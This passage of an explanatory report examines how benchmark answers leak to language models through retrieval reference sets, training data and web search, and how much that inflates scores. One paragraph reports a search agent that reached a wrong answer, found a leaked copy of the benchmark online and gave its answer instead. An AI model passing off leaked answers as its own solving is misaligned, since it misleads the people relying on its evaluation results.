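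θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + η × ∇ log p(nᵢ; θᵢ₋₁)

The model then makes its predictions with the final weights, and the system resets them to their original values before the next test text. (Long neighbours take several steps.)

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) traces the idea to a statistical method from the 1970s that fits a separate straight line around each new point. Together, these lines can follow a curve that no single line could. Similarly, a small language model may do better if it only has to fit one question at a time.

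Hardt and Sun measured success in bits per byte, which is proportional to the average of −log p, so lower is better. They also tried putting the neighbours in the prompt and blending their word frequencies into the output. These are results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights:

| Type of text | Model alone | Neighbours in the prompt | Blended output | Training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
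| The whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Company emails (Enron) | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Books (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Training on neighbours clearly worked best overall, but the other two methods were at a disadvantage. GPT-2's prompt holds only about 1,000 tokens, which limited how much neighbouring text could fit in it. The blending method was simplified to search once per text, because searching again at every word would have taken too much computation.

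The gains were much smaller for GPT-Neo, which had already trained on the whole Pile. Its bits per byte fell by 25% on code, but by at most 3% on the other five large types of text. The method therefore seems to help mainly by showing a model kinds of text it hasn't learned well. In a sample of held-out test texts, about 4% had a near-exact match in the store.

The search could also have leaked information about the answers, because the system used the whole test text to find neighbours, including the words it would have to predict. When Hardt and Sun searched with the first half of each text and tested on the second half, the results hardly changed. For the smallest GPT-2, bits per byte fell to 83% of the starting value instead of 82%.

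Another problem is that the closest neighbours may be copies of one another, so the model keeps learning the same thing. In *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching*, Khamis and Maalouf (2026) choose neighbours whose weighted average is close to the question's embedding. Suppose the question is at (3, 4), and the store has two identical texts at (2, 5) and another at (5, 2). A search for the two closest would return the identical pair. Since (3, 4) is two thirds of (2, 5) plus one third of (5, 2), their method would instead take two training steps on one of the identical texts and one on the text at (5, 2). It can save time by reusing the gradient when it repeats a step on the same text.

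With two seconds per question, this reduced GPT-2's bits per byte to an average of 73.1% of the starting value on 12 types of text, compared with 77.6% for plain nearest neighbours and 76.6% for an earlier method for avoiding repetition. However, plain nearest neighbours did slightly better on maths problems.

These experiments used ordinary text, but the same steps would work with labelled messages. As with a reference set, deleting a message would remove its influence from all later answers. But the model isn't frozen, because its weights change before each answer, even if they are reset afterwards. The company would also need access to the weights. COLD-Steer, by contrast, answers with the original weights.

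### "No training" can still involve labels

Developers often compare an adapted model with a zero-shot one, which answers without any labelled examples. Even if the adapted model was not trained, it may have used thousands of correct answers. Cai and colleagues' training-free method drew its lessons from 100 maths problems with known answers, while Zheng and colleagues' method compares a model's own attempts and uses no correct answers.

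*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026) describes a method that simplifies part of a model's weights without calculating gradients, so it involves no training in the usual sense. However, it tries several simplifications and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on a labelled 20% of each dataset. On the other 80%, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, by an average of 11.3 points across eight datasets.

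The untouched GPT-J had no labelled examples. Two earlier methods that chose simplifications using the same share of labelled data gained 8.2 and 10.1 points, so the new method beat them by 3.1 and 1.2 points respectively. The company should therefore compare its reference set with a model fine-tuned on the same messages as well as with the zero-shot model. Otherwise, it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the lookup and how much would have come from any reasonable use of the labels.

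## What happens when a test question is also in the reference set?

Test questions can get into a reference set quite easily. The company's staff might choose 1,000 old messages from it for a test and forget to remove them from it, or a customer might send the same complaint twice. During the test, the system can then look up the message and find the right team's name attached to it.

### Why similarity search finds the copy

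If the system chose its examples at random, a copy of the test question in the reference set would rarely end up in the prompt. With 5,000 stored messages and room for three in the prompt, the chance of picking one particular message is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%.

When a test question is also in the reference set, a similarity search will almost always find the copy. The same text gets the same embedding each time, so the copy has a cosine similarity of 1 with the test question, the highest possible. A second copy could tie with it, and reworded copies usually rank just below.

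Raw dot products are an exception. The message about the missing goods had the embedding (3, 4), and its dot product with an exact copy is 25. Its dot product with the next-day delivery complaint, at (5, 12), is 63, so a system that ranked examples this way would put the complaint above the copy. Rubin and colleagues' retriever uses dot products, so a copy isn't guaranteed to come first, though it would probably still score well.

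When a system blends neighbours into the output probabilities, a copy gets the largest possible weight. In the earlier example, the model gave A 0.60 and B 0.40, but the system answered B because two of the three neighbours had that label and the neighbours counted for half of the blend. Suppose A is correct and the store also contains a copy of the question, labelled A. The copy's weight is exp(0) = 1, and it takes the place of the farthest neighbour:

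| Neighbour's label | Distance | Weight, exp(−distance) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the copy) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.212 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.212 |

The blended probabilities are now

p(A) = 0.5 × 0.576 + 0.5 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59

p(B) = 0.5 × 0.424 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.41

The answer changes back to A, although the system is no better than before at telling A from B. The copy has even more influence when the other neighbours are farther away. If both B examples were at distance 5, the copy would have about 99% of the neighbours' weight.

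### The copying effect

When the demonstrations are in the prompt, no formula determines how much a copy of the test question affects the answer, so researchers have to measure it. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Z-ICL* after noticing a limit to the earlier finding that random labels hardly matter. Correct and random labels led to similar accuracy when they gave GPT-J randomly chosen reviews as demonstrations, but random labels did much more harm when they used the test review's nearest neighbours.

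One of their test reviews says a music player may be "really cool" but complains about the price. The prompt's three demonstrations included a very similar complaint about a player's price. The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labelled "great", and "terrible" when the researchers changed only that label to "terrible". They used the term "copying effect" for the model's tendency to repeat the label of a very similar demonstration.

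They then put an exact copy of the test review among the demonstrations, with either the correct or the wrong label. The reviews came from a product review dataset with two possible labels. The table shows how often each model repeated the copy's label.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J (6 billion weights) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |
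| Both together | 82.3% | 88.0% |

The figures for correct labels exaggerate the copying, because a model that ignored the copy would still get many reviews right. A rough correction is to suppose that the model copies with probability q and otherwise answers by itself with accuracy a. For GPT-J,

q + (1 − q) × a = 0.908

q + (1 − q) × (1 − a) = 0.739

Adding the two lines gives 1 + q = 1.647, so q is about 0.65 and a is about 0.74. The estimate is at least plausible, because GPT-J got 73.2% of these reviews right with no demonstrations. For GPT-NeoX, q is about 0.76, which means the larger model copied more.

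These results use an unusual scoring method, which compares how probable the review is after each label instead of how probable each label is after the review. The rates could differ with ordinary scoring.

Lyu and colleagues wanted to reduce copying because their method pairs sentences from ordinary text with random labels. With the nearest sentences, GPT-J's accuracy on the product reviews was 62.1%, well below its score with no demonstrations. Accuracy rose to 80.1% when they used the sentences next to the nearest ones and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great".

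Kossen and colleagues found that a model doesn't always give the label shown in the prompt when the prompt contains a single copy of the test question. They tested several Llama and Falcon models on film reviews, with ten examples in the prompt. One exact copy of the test review didn't help with ordinary labels, since accuracy was already high. It helped when the researchers swapped the two labels or used arbitrary ones, but accuracy still fell short of 100%. With four copies, accuracy was perfect for every kind of label. The researchers consider this behaviour sensible if any one example might have the wrong label.

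A reference set that contains the same question several times is therefore a bigger problem than one with a single copy. The order of examples in the prompt may make this worse, because Kossen and colleagues also found that models rely more on examples near the end, where many systems put the best match.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why one copy of the test question doesn't always determine the model's answer. It traces how three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights choose between two labels. The activations at each label in the prompt come to encode both that label and the class of the sentence before it. At the test question, the model uses the label stored with the matching class. An exact copy would match, but so would every other example of the same class, and those could outweigh a copy with the wrong label.

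### Do newer models copy too?

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are old models, and most work on newer ones has tested something slightly different from a labelled copy. The nearest equivalent is in *Pigeonholing* (2026), where Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues asked models a question when the conversation already contained a wrong answer, either suggested by the user or given earlier by the model. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and performance dropped by 38% on maths and 40% on coding.

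The drop grew as the number of times the same mistake appeared rose from one to five, much as extra copies had made copying more reliable in the film review test. Models also tended to repeat a correct solution when other solutions would have worked. However, a model may go along with a user's suggestion for reasons that don't apply to a retrieved example, so these figures don't show how often models copy retrieved examples.

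Similar but different questions can mislead newer models as well. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models closely related problems with full solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model. On AIME 2025, one solved example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied steps or even the final answer. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8, but the first was to find the smallest difference between two numbers and the second was about divisibility by 22. The model carried over a sum of 18 that made sense only in the first.

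Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and following the rules give different answers. A prompt might define the ending "-or" for big things, "-um" for one thing and "-nak" for many. It then gives "zud-or-um" as the form for "big one zud", and the model must produce the form for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

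Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rules. In one model that the researchers tracked during training, the closest example had the most influence early on, but the requested meaning had more later.

These results are encouraging for near matches but give little reassurance about exact copies. If the stored question is identical to the test question, the copied answer is correct, so even a model that copies only when it should would benefit from the leak.

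*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) gives another reason to expect this. Language models seem to follow retrieved examples more closely when the examples are more relevant, and an exact copy of the test question is as relevant as an example can be. Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three models, including GPT-4o mini, with a simple vote among the same retrieved examples. On news articles, where the examples were highly relevant, the models mostly chose the same labels as the vote. With ten examples, the vote was 88% accurate and the models 88% or 89%. On film reviews, where the examples were less relevant, the vote was 72% accurate and the models between 90% and 93%, probably because the models could fall back on what they had learned in training.

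Wrong labels elsewhere in the prompt seem to matter much less. In *MIR-Bench* (2025), 15 models had to work out a pattern from 64 or more examples, and their accuracy fell only slightly when up to an eighth of the examples were wrong. No single example in those tasks contained the answer, so the correct examples could outweigh a few wrong ones.

### How much does a leak add to the score?

Let ρ be the share of test questions whose answers leak. On those questions, let c be the accuracy with the leak and a the accuracy with a purged reference set, from which the designers have removed every overlapping example. If b is the accuracy on all the other questions, then

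score with the leak = (1 − ρ) × b + ρ × c

score without it = (1 − ρ) × b + ρ × a

Subtracting the second from the first gives

inflation = ρ × (c − a)

Suppose a model scores 60% on questions that aren't in the reference set and 95% on questions that are. A 5% overlap then adds 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 points to its overall score, and a 30% overlap adds 10.5 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, 1.75 points is about the size of the standard error, so the increase would be hard to notice. Unlike random error, it doesn't shrink as the test gets longer.

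A leak can also hide differences between models. The table compares two models that would score 60% and 65% without a leak. Both get 95% on leaked questions, which are as hard as the rest.

| Overlap | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.00% | 65.00% | 5.00 points |
| 5% | 61.75% | 66.50% | 4.75 points |
| 30% | 70.50% | 74.00% | 3.50 points |
| 100% | 95.00% | 95.00% | None |

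The weaker model gains more because it had more questions left to get right. If the models copy at different rates, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the weaker model gets 98% of leaked questions right and the stronger one only 75%. With a 30% overlap, the weaker model scores 71.4% and the stronger one 68.0%.

The copying probability q from the review test fits into the same formula. A model that copies a correct answer with probability q has c = q + (1 − q) × a, so the inflation is ρ × q × (1 − a). With q = 0.65 and a 30% overlap, a model with 74% accuracy gains about 5 points, while one with 20% accuracy gains nearly 16. A leak therefore inflates scores most on hard benchmarks, where models score low without help.

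In practice, c can be well below 100%. Geng and colleagues' blended system still got about half the questions wrong in some sets, even when the right answer was always among the neighbours. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that models also got some questions wrong that had leaked into their training data, and that removing the leaked questions from a benchmark raised some models' scores. The leak may still have helped those models if the leaked questions were harder than the others.

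### Kinds of overlap

A stored example can overlap with a test question to different degrees. Take the test question "A shop sells pens at £3 each. How much do 14 pens cost?", whose answer is £42:

| Kind of overlap | Stored example | What the system can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question, with the answer £42 | The answer |
| Near-duplicate | "Pens are £3 apiece. What would you pay for 14?" (£42) | The answer, if the model recognises the question |
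| Same template | "A shop sells pens at £4 each. How much do 15 pens cost?" (£60) | The method, but a wrong answer if the model copies |
| Same answer only | "A scarf costs £50 and is £8 off. What is the price?" (£42) | The right number, with nothing to connect it to the question |
| Same task | "A train goes 50 miles an hour for 3 hours. How far does it go?" (150 miles) | The format and the general approach |

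How much each kind of overlap reveals depends on the task. In Valentino and colleagues' logic test, the template determines the label, so a shared template reveals the answer just as a copy of the question would. A shared answer reveals very little when there are only two labels, because about half the reference set has it. It reveals more when the answer is a rare name, since the demonstrations can suggest which answers are possible.

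Questions about the same source passage also need checking one by one. Suppose one question about an article on a bridge asks when it opened, and another asks who designed it. Knowing the answer to one doesn't help answer the other. But if the stored question is "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1932?", its wording gives the opening year even though its label doesn't.

### Where does a leak begin?

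Few people would object to a reference set that contains other questions on the same task, since that is its purpose. Researchers disagree more about reference questions that nearly match a test question, and about whether retrieving a stored answer is a fault.

For the company, it may be exactly what the system should do. Customers often have the same problems, and a system that recognises a repeated complaint and sends it to the right team is working well. If 30% of next month's messages will be near-duplicates of stored ones, a test with 30% overlap gives the right forecast, and a purged reference set would give one that is too low. More generally, if r is the share of repeats in real use, the test overstates the system's future accuracy by

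(ρ − r) × (c − a)

With 30% overlap in the test, 10% repeats in use and the same accuracies as before, the forecast is 7 points too high.

*EvoWeave* (2026) makes a similar argument for AI agents. Its agent works through the test tasks in order, and notes from each task are available for later ones. The paper calls this continual learning and regards it as the setting in which stored experience is meant to be useful. Each run starts with an empty memory, and a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, so the benchmark's own labels never enter the memory. This removes the most direct kind of leak. But if two test tasks are near-duplicates, the agent can still use its work on the earlier one, so the score depends partly on how repetitive the benchmark is.

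For the main results in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent builds a memory from a set of tasks and then tries the same tasks again. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent does better on a task it has met before, but it can't show that the lessons carry over to other tasks. To test that, the researchers ran a separate experiment that used different tasks for building the memory and for testing.

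The case against counting retrieved answers is clearest when a test is meant to measure problem-solving. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports that a coding agent with unrestricted web access completed 93.3% of 344 programming tasks without any memory, often because it found existing solutions online. The researchers concluded that the score reflected answer retrieval more than problem-solving ability. The high score also left little room to measure whether a memory helped, which is the narrowing of differences that the formula predicts.

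Researchers who agree to exclude leaks still have to decide how similar a stored problem can be to a test question. For a system that retrieves solved maths problems, *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) removes stored problems whose similarity to a test question is above 0.90, but keeps problems with the same structure. On 500 questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the closest remaining example had an average similarity of 0.864 and a maximum of 0.898. Many of these examples were therefore only a few hundredths below the cut-off, and a slightly different threshold would have changed what the system could retrieve.

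Keeping problems with the same structure is defensible if the claim is that the system can apply a known method to new numbers, but not if the claim is that the model worked out the method by itself. Similarly, the company's 70.5% could accurately describe how its system performs with that reference set and still be poor evidence that the system can reason about messages unlike any it has stored.

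### How does this differ from training contamination?

Test questions can also get into the training text of a model, whose weights may then store the answers. This is called training contamination, and it works quite differently from having a copy in a reference set.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of test set contamination by training small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. The models had 34 to 344 million weights, and the number of copies ranged from none to 3,162. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum.

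The search can find a test question that appears only once in the reference set, and the solution is then copied into the prompt. A model that relies on its weights has to reproduce the solution from memory. A single copy in the training data still made the correct solutions more probable than the researchers' fitted curves predicted for any amount of training on clean text, but the model couldn't write those solutions out.

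The gains also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded some problems and changed the numbers in others. The contaminated models then got almost none right. A similarity search is much less sensitive to wording, so it could still match a reworded question to its stored copy and retrieve the answer.

Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect, because the copies made up a smaller share of the training text. For the largest model, 100 copies were about 2% of that text. Adding a million unrelated messages to a reference set wouldn't weaken a copy's effect, because the copy would still be the test question's nearest neighbour.

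Contaminated models' scores also fell by a factor of up to 40 when the models picked words at random according to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most probable one. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong word could make the model deviate from the memorised text.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to large commercial models. The study covered one benchmark and models with at most 344 million weights, and its larger models gained more from the same number of copies. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives examples of models that have memorised well-known tests. After answering the first question of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one model wrote out the next two test questions with their worked solutions, although neither was in the prompt. Purging the company's reference set would not remove answers like these, because they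 are in the model's weights.

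## How much overlap has been found, and how far did it raise scores?

Designers usually take a reference set from the training part of a dataset, so any overlap with the test part puts test answers in the set. Researchers have checked many datasets and found that the overlap ranges from almost none to about a third of the test questions, and is sometimes far larger.

Researchers know less about how much overlap raises frozen models' scores. Only one of the studies below counted overlap in labelled reference sets that frozen models then used, and its researchers removed the copies before testing. Two others measured how often a lookup that copies the nearest stored answer is right, with no language model writing the answer. The rest studied models trained on the overlapping text, or systems that came across answers by searching. Those studies are good evidence of how overlap arises, but the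 effect on scores could be quite different with a labelled reference set.

### Questions that appear in both parts

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three well-known datasets of factual questions. The standard splits were random, and no question appeared word for word in both the training and test sets. Annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per dataset with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, and marked any that asked the same thing.

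| Dataset | Test questions repeated in training | Test answers that occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

One test question was "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set included "who played pink in the movie the wall". Of 100 repeats the researchers checked, 81 differed by only a word or two. Repeated questions in Natural Questions had 2.8 matches each on average, so deleting only the closest match would often leave another.

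Lewis and colleagues then compared systems on repeated and new questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder, the best system at the time, read 100 Wikipedia passages before answering. T5 and BART answered from their weights alone. The last two systems in the table found the most similar training question and copied its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
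|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5 (11 billion weights) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying, using embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Copying, using shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Copying answers with embeddings is about the simplest way to use a labelled reference set. It scored slightly higher than BART overall, although it could only give answers that were in the set. It got 69.4% of the repeated questions right, and those questions account for most of its score.

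The table also allows a rough estimate of each system's accuracy on new questions of both kinds. For Fusion-in-Decoder, it is

(51.4 − 0.325 × 71.3) / 0.675 ≈ 42%

For BART, the same calculation gives about 7%. So if the repeated questions were as hard as the others, they raised Fusion-in-Decoder's score by up to 10 points and BART's by up to 20. They were probably easier, because people tend to ask the same questions about famous people and places. Liu, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* that it was unclear what made the new questions difficult.

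This affects how to read the 2021 experiments with GPT-3, which took their demonstrations from the training parts of these three datasets. On Natural Questions, using nearest neighbours as demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy by 11.4 points. The leak could account for the whole gain, although the published scores don't show whether it did. For that to be true, accuracy on the repeated third of the questions must have risen by about 35 points, which is possible because copying alone gets 69.4% of them right. The leak doesn't always help that much, since TriviaQA has just as many repeats and the same kind of lookup slightly lowered GPT-3's score there.

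### Copying the nearest label on other tasks

In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) applied the copying method to a wider range of tasks. For each test example, they copied the label of the training example with the highest cosine similarity. The table compares their results using a general-purpose embedding model with those of random guessing and a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model.

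| Dataset | Task | Guessing | Copying the nearest label | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Sorting news by topic | 25.7% | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| TweetEval | Judging whether tweets are positive | 45.5% | 81.1% | 94.6% |
| SST-2 | Judging sentences from film reviews | 48.9% | 78.9% | 96.8% |
| IMDb | Judging whole film reviews | 50.2% | 72.8% | 95.2% |
| MRPC | Recognising rewordings | 56.5% | 62.7% | 92.1% |
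| MNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 33.2% | 45.9% | 89.9% |
| ANLI | The same, with questions written to fool models | 33.9% | 35.3% | 57.4% |
| WinoGrande | Filling a gap using common sense | 49.6% | 51.8% | 78.4% |

Copying the nearest example's label worked best on text that people had written for their own purposes, such as news and tweets, and hardly beat guessing on questions designed to be difficult. The company's messages are more like news and tweets, so copying might send most of them to the right team. If the company's full system scores 91% and copying alone scores 90%, the language model adds only one percentage point.

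High accuracy from copying doesn't prove an answer leak, though. For example, one AG News test article was about the insurer Allianz contesting a court ruling on the World Trade Center attacks, and its nearest neighbour was another report on Allianz and the same ruling. A system that labels both as business has classified them correctly, and could do the same with next month's news. Kambhatla and colleagues call this broader similarity "overlap" and say they don't regard it as good or bad in itself.

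They also split each test set by whether the nearest training example had the same label as the test example. On AG News, the fine-tuned model got 98.4% right when the labels matched and 69.5% when they didn't. The researchers then read 100 test examples, drawn from five datasets, whose nearest training example had a different label, and judged most of them to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. No system can do well on such examples, so the 29-point gap doesn't measure copying.

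The evidence that misleading neighbours lower accuracy was better on the harder tasks. Among the ANLI questions whose nearest neighbour in the training data had a different label, the fine-tuned model got 60.3% right in the group least similar to the training data and 49.2% in the most similar group. It seems to have carried over the labels of similar training examples to questions with different answers.

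### Counting copies in an actual reference set

Winata, Huang and colleagues (2023) made the most direct count in *Multilingual Few-Shot Learning via Language Model Retrieval*. They gave two frozen models demonstrations from the training sets of five datasets, choosing the ones most similar to the test question. All five had some examples that appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Dataset | Task | Overlap |
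|---|---|---|
| Multi-NLU, English | Recognising what a user wants | 31.08% |
| Multi-NLU, Spanish | The same | 13.41% |
| MTOP, four languages | The same | 1.00% to 2.86% |
| SNIPS | The same | 1.61% |
| TREC | Sorting questions by type | 1.49% |
| SST-2 | Judging sentences from film reviews | 0.56% |

Winata and colleagues removed the identical examples from the reference sets because the search would otherwise have picked them. This was right for their purpose, but we can't tell from their results how much the copies would have raised the scores. They also don't state whether the percentages are shares of the test part or the training part, and only a share of the test part could serve as ρ in the inflation formula.

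If 31.08% is a share of the test set, a system that scored 80% without the copies would gain about 6 points on English Multi-NLU by getting every copied question right. On SST-2, the same assumptions give a gain of about a tenth of a point. The overlap may differ because a short command such as "set an alarm" is likely to appear many times in a collection of user requests, while two reviewers rarely write the same sentence.

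Removing identical examples left some very similar ones. The test request "find movie times" still had "fine movie times" as its nearest neighbour, with the same label. In the cross-language tests, the Spanish request "Cambia mi alarma de 5pm a 7pm esta noche" retrieved its English translation, "Change my alarm from 5pm to 7pm tonight". The overlap rates therefore probably undercount near-duplicates, which may still have raised the published scores.

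### When a large overlap had a small effect

Research on search engines offers a reassuring result, though it applies only partly to reference sets. *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues, 2022) examines models that rank documents by how well they answer a query. Developers often train these models on MS MARCO and ORCAS, which together have more than 10 million queries, and then test them on small benchmarks. Of the 250 topics in the Robust04 benchmark, 69% had a near-duplicate among the training queries, as did 74% and 76% of the topics in two newer benchmarks with 50 topics each.

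The researchers trained five kinds of model on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. For Robust04, they kept the number of leaked examples at 1,000, which was all of the smallest set but less than 1% of the largest. The leak had less effect as leaked examples made up a smaller share of the training set. The table shows results for monoT5, the best of the five models, with the training set size chosen by cross-validation. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top.

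| Benchmark | No leak | Near-duplicate queries in training | Test topics in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| Common Core 2017 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| Common Core 2018 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |

Most of the differences across the five models weren't statistically significant, but a leak could still change which of two models came out ahead. On Robust04, a model called KNRM scored 0.194 without the leak, just behind another called Duet at 0.201. With near-duplicates in its training data, KNRM scored 0.214 and would have overtaken Duet.

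Leaks through a reference set may have larger effects, for two reasons. First, the near-duplicate queries came with relevant documents from a different collection, so they didn't reveal which newspaper articles to rank first in the test. Fröbe and colleagues suggest that the age of the articles may also have weakened the effect on Robust04. Second, their leaked examples mattered less when they were a small part of the training data, whereas a similarity search can find one copy among millions of other examples.

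Work on retrieval models supports the second point. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced Retro, which consults a very large store of unlabelled text as it predicts the next word. Retro benefited more than ordinary models when a test passage overlapped with its training text. But it also predicted better than they did on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest stored text, so overlap explains only part of its advantage. Geng and colleagues blended neighbours into the output of frozen models. They lost most of their improvement on Wikipedia text when they removed overlapping documents.

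### One source for both parts

Some of the largest overlaps arise because the training and test examples come from the same source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report that this happened when they trained open models to reason in Greek and tested them on maths, common sense and logic. Their program checked most sources of training data for test questions but skipped ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems, because they assumed they were using it only for testing. Some of their training data came from it too.

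Of the 450 logic questions in the test, 175 (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The maths and common-sense questions had no such matches. In the full pool of 1,326 logic questions, the researchers removed 782 (59%) because they overlapped, leaving 544.

Removing the 175 questions from the test changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. With 275 questions left, a change of a few points could easily be chance. The score also averages results over three possible answers (true, false and unknown), so it can shift if few questions of one kind remain. Neither effect is likely to explain a change of 22 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think some models had memorised more of the questions than others. If so, the leak distorted both the models' scores and the comparisons between them.

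These models had trained on the overlapping questions, so their results don't show how much a frozen model would gain by looking them up. But training didn't cause the overlap, and the researchers would have missed the same 175 questions if they had put the same logic problems in a reference set. The company would run the same risk if it took its stored messages and test messages from one archive, where the same customer may have written three times about the same parcel.

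A new random split doesn't solve this problem if there are copies throughout the collection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, found that 35.2% of the test images and 35.4% of the validation images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training part. If an unlucky split had caused the overlap, the two figures would probably have differed more. The rate also varied widely by document type, with 82.2% for technical specifications and 2.0% for file folders. Near-copies are natural among specifications and invoices because organisations reuse the same forms, and a company's standard letters might be similar.

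Other datasets have hardly any overlap. *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026), a benchmark for medical search in several languages, compared 12,310 test queries with the 137,000 examples used to train an embedding model. Only 22 queries appeared in both, and 20 of them were short medical terms such as "airway resistance", all from one task.

Using a different source for the reference set reduces overlap, but it can also make the neighbours less useful. In tests by Kambhatla and colleagues, copying labels from SST-2's film-review sentences gave the right answer for 78.9% of SST-2's test sentences and 69.9% of IMDb's longer reviews. Both datasets are about films, but only SST-2 has single sentences, so the difference probably reflects the kind of text more than any leak. If accuracy falls after a designer changes the source, the designer therefore can't assume that overlap had inflated the earlier score by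 the full amount of the fall.

### The open web as a reference set

An agent with web search has access to a reference set that nobody controls. Researchers often publish benchmarks with their answers, and other people copy them to new sites, so a search can find the test question with its answer attached. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. The web isn't strictly a labelled reference set, because most of it isn't labelled, but the answer reaches the model in much the same way, through a lookup during the test without changing its weights.

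Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The agents answered each GPQA question four times. The table shows how often an agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets.

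| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research first reached a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, then found the correct one in a copy of the dataset and gave that instead. Its accuracy on this benchmark was more than 20 points higher on questions where it had found a copy than on the rest, and Sonar Pro's was more than 10 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro correctly answered every question where they had found a copy, about 7 points better than on the rest, but there were only 52 and 48 such questions, respectively.

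The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, a leak affecting 3.4% of the questions would add about half a point to the overall score. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated two leading models on Humanity's Last Exam.

Hugging Face isn't the only site with leaked answers, so the half-point estimate may be too low. When the agents could use only pages from before each benchmark's release, they scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with the whole web. Some of that difference may come from copies of the answers on other sites. But newer pages also contain legitimate information, and Perplexity's date filter can miss pages that have no date.

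The leak rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

### Why leaked questions can look harmless

On GPQA, the agents did no better on questions where they had found a copy of the dataset than on the others, and sometimes did slightly worse. But when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy fell, so the copies had probably helped it.

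The most likely explanation is that the leaked questions were harder. Scores on GPQA barely changed when the agents had no web access, so they could answer most of the questions without searching. Agents may search for longer on difficult questions, and so find a copy of the dataset more often. The leaked answers could then raise their accuracy on those questions to about that on the easier ones.

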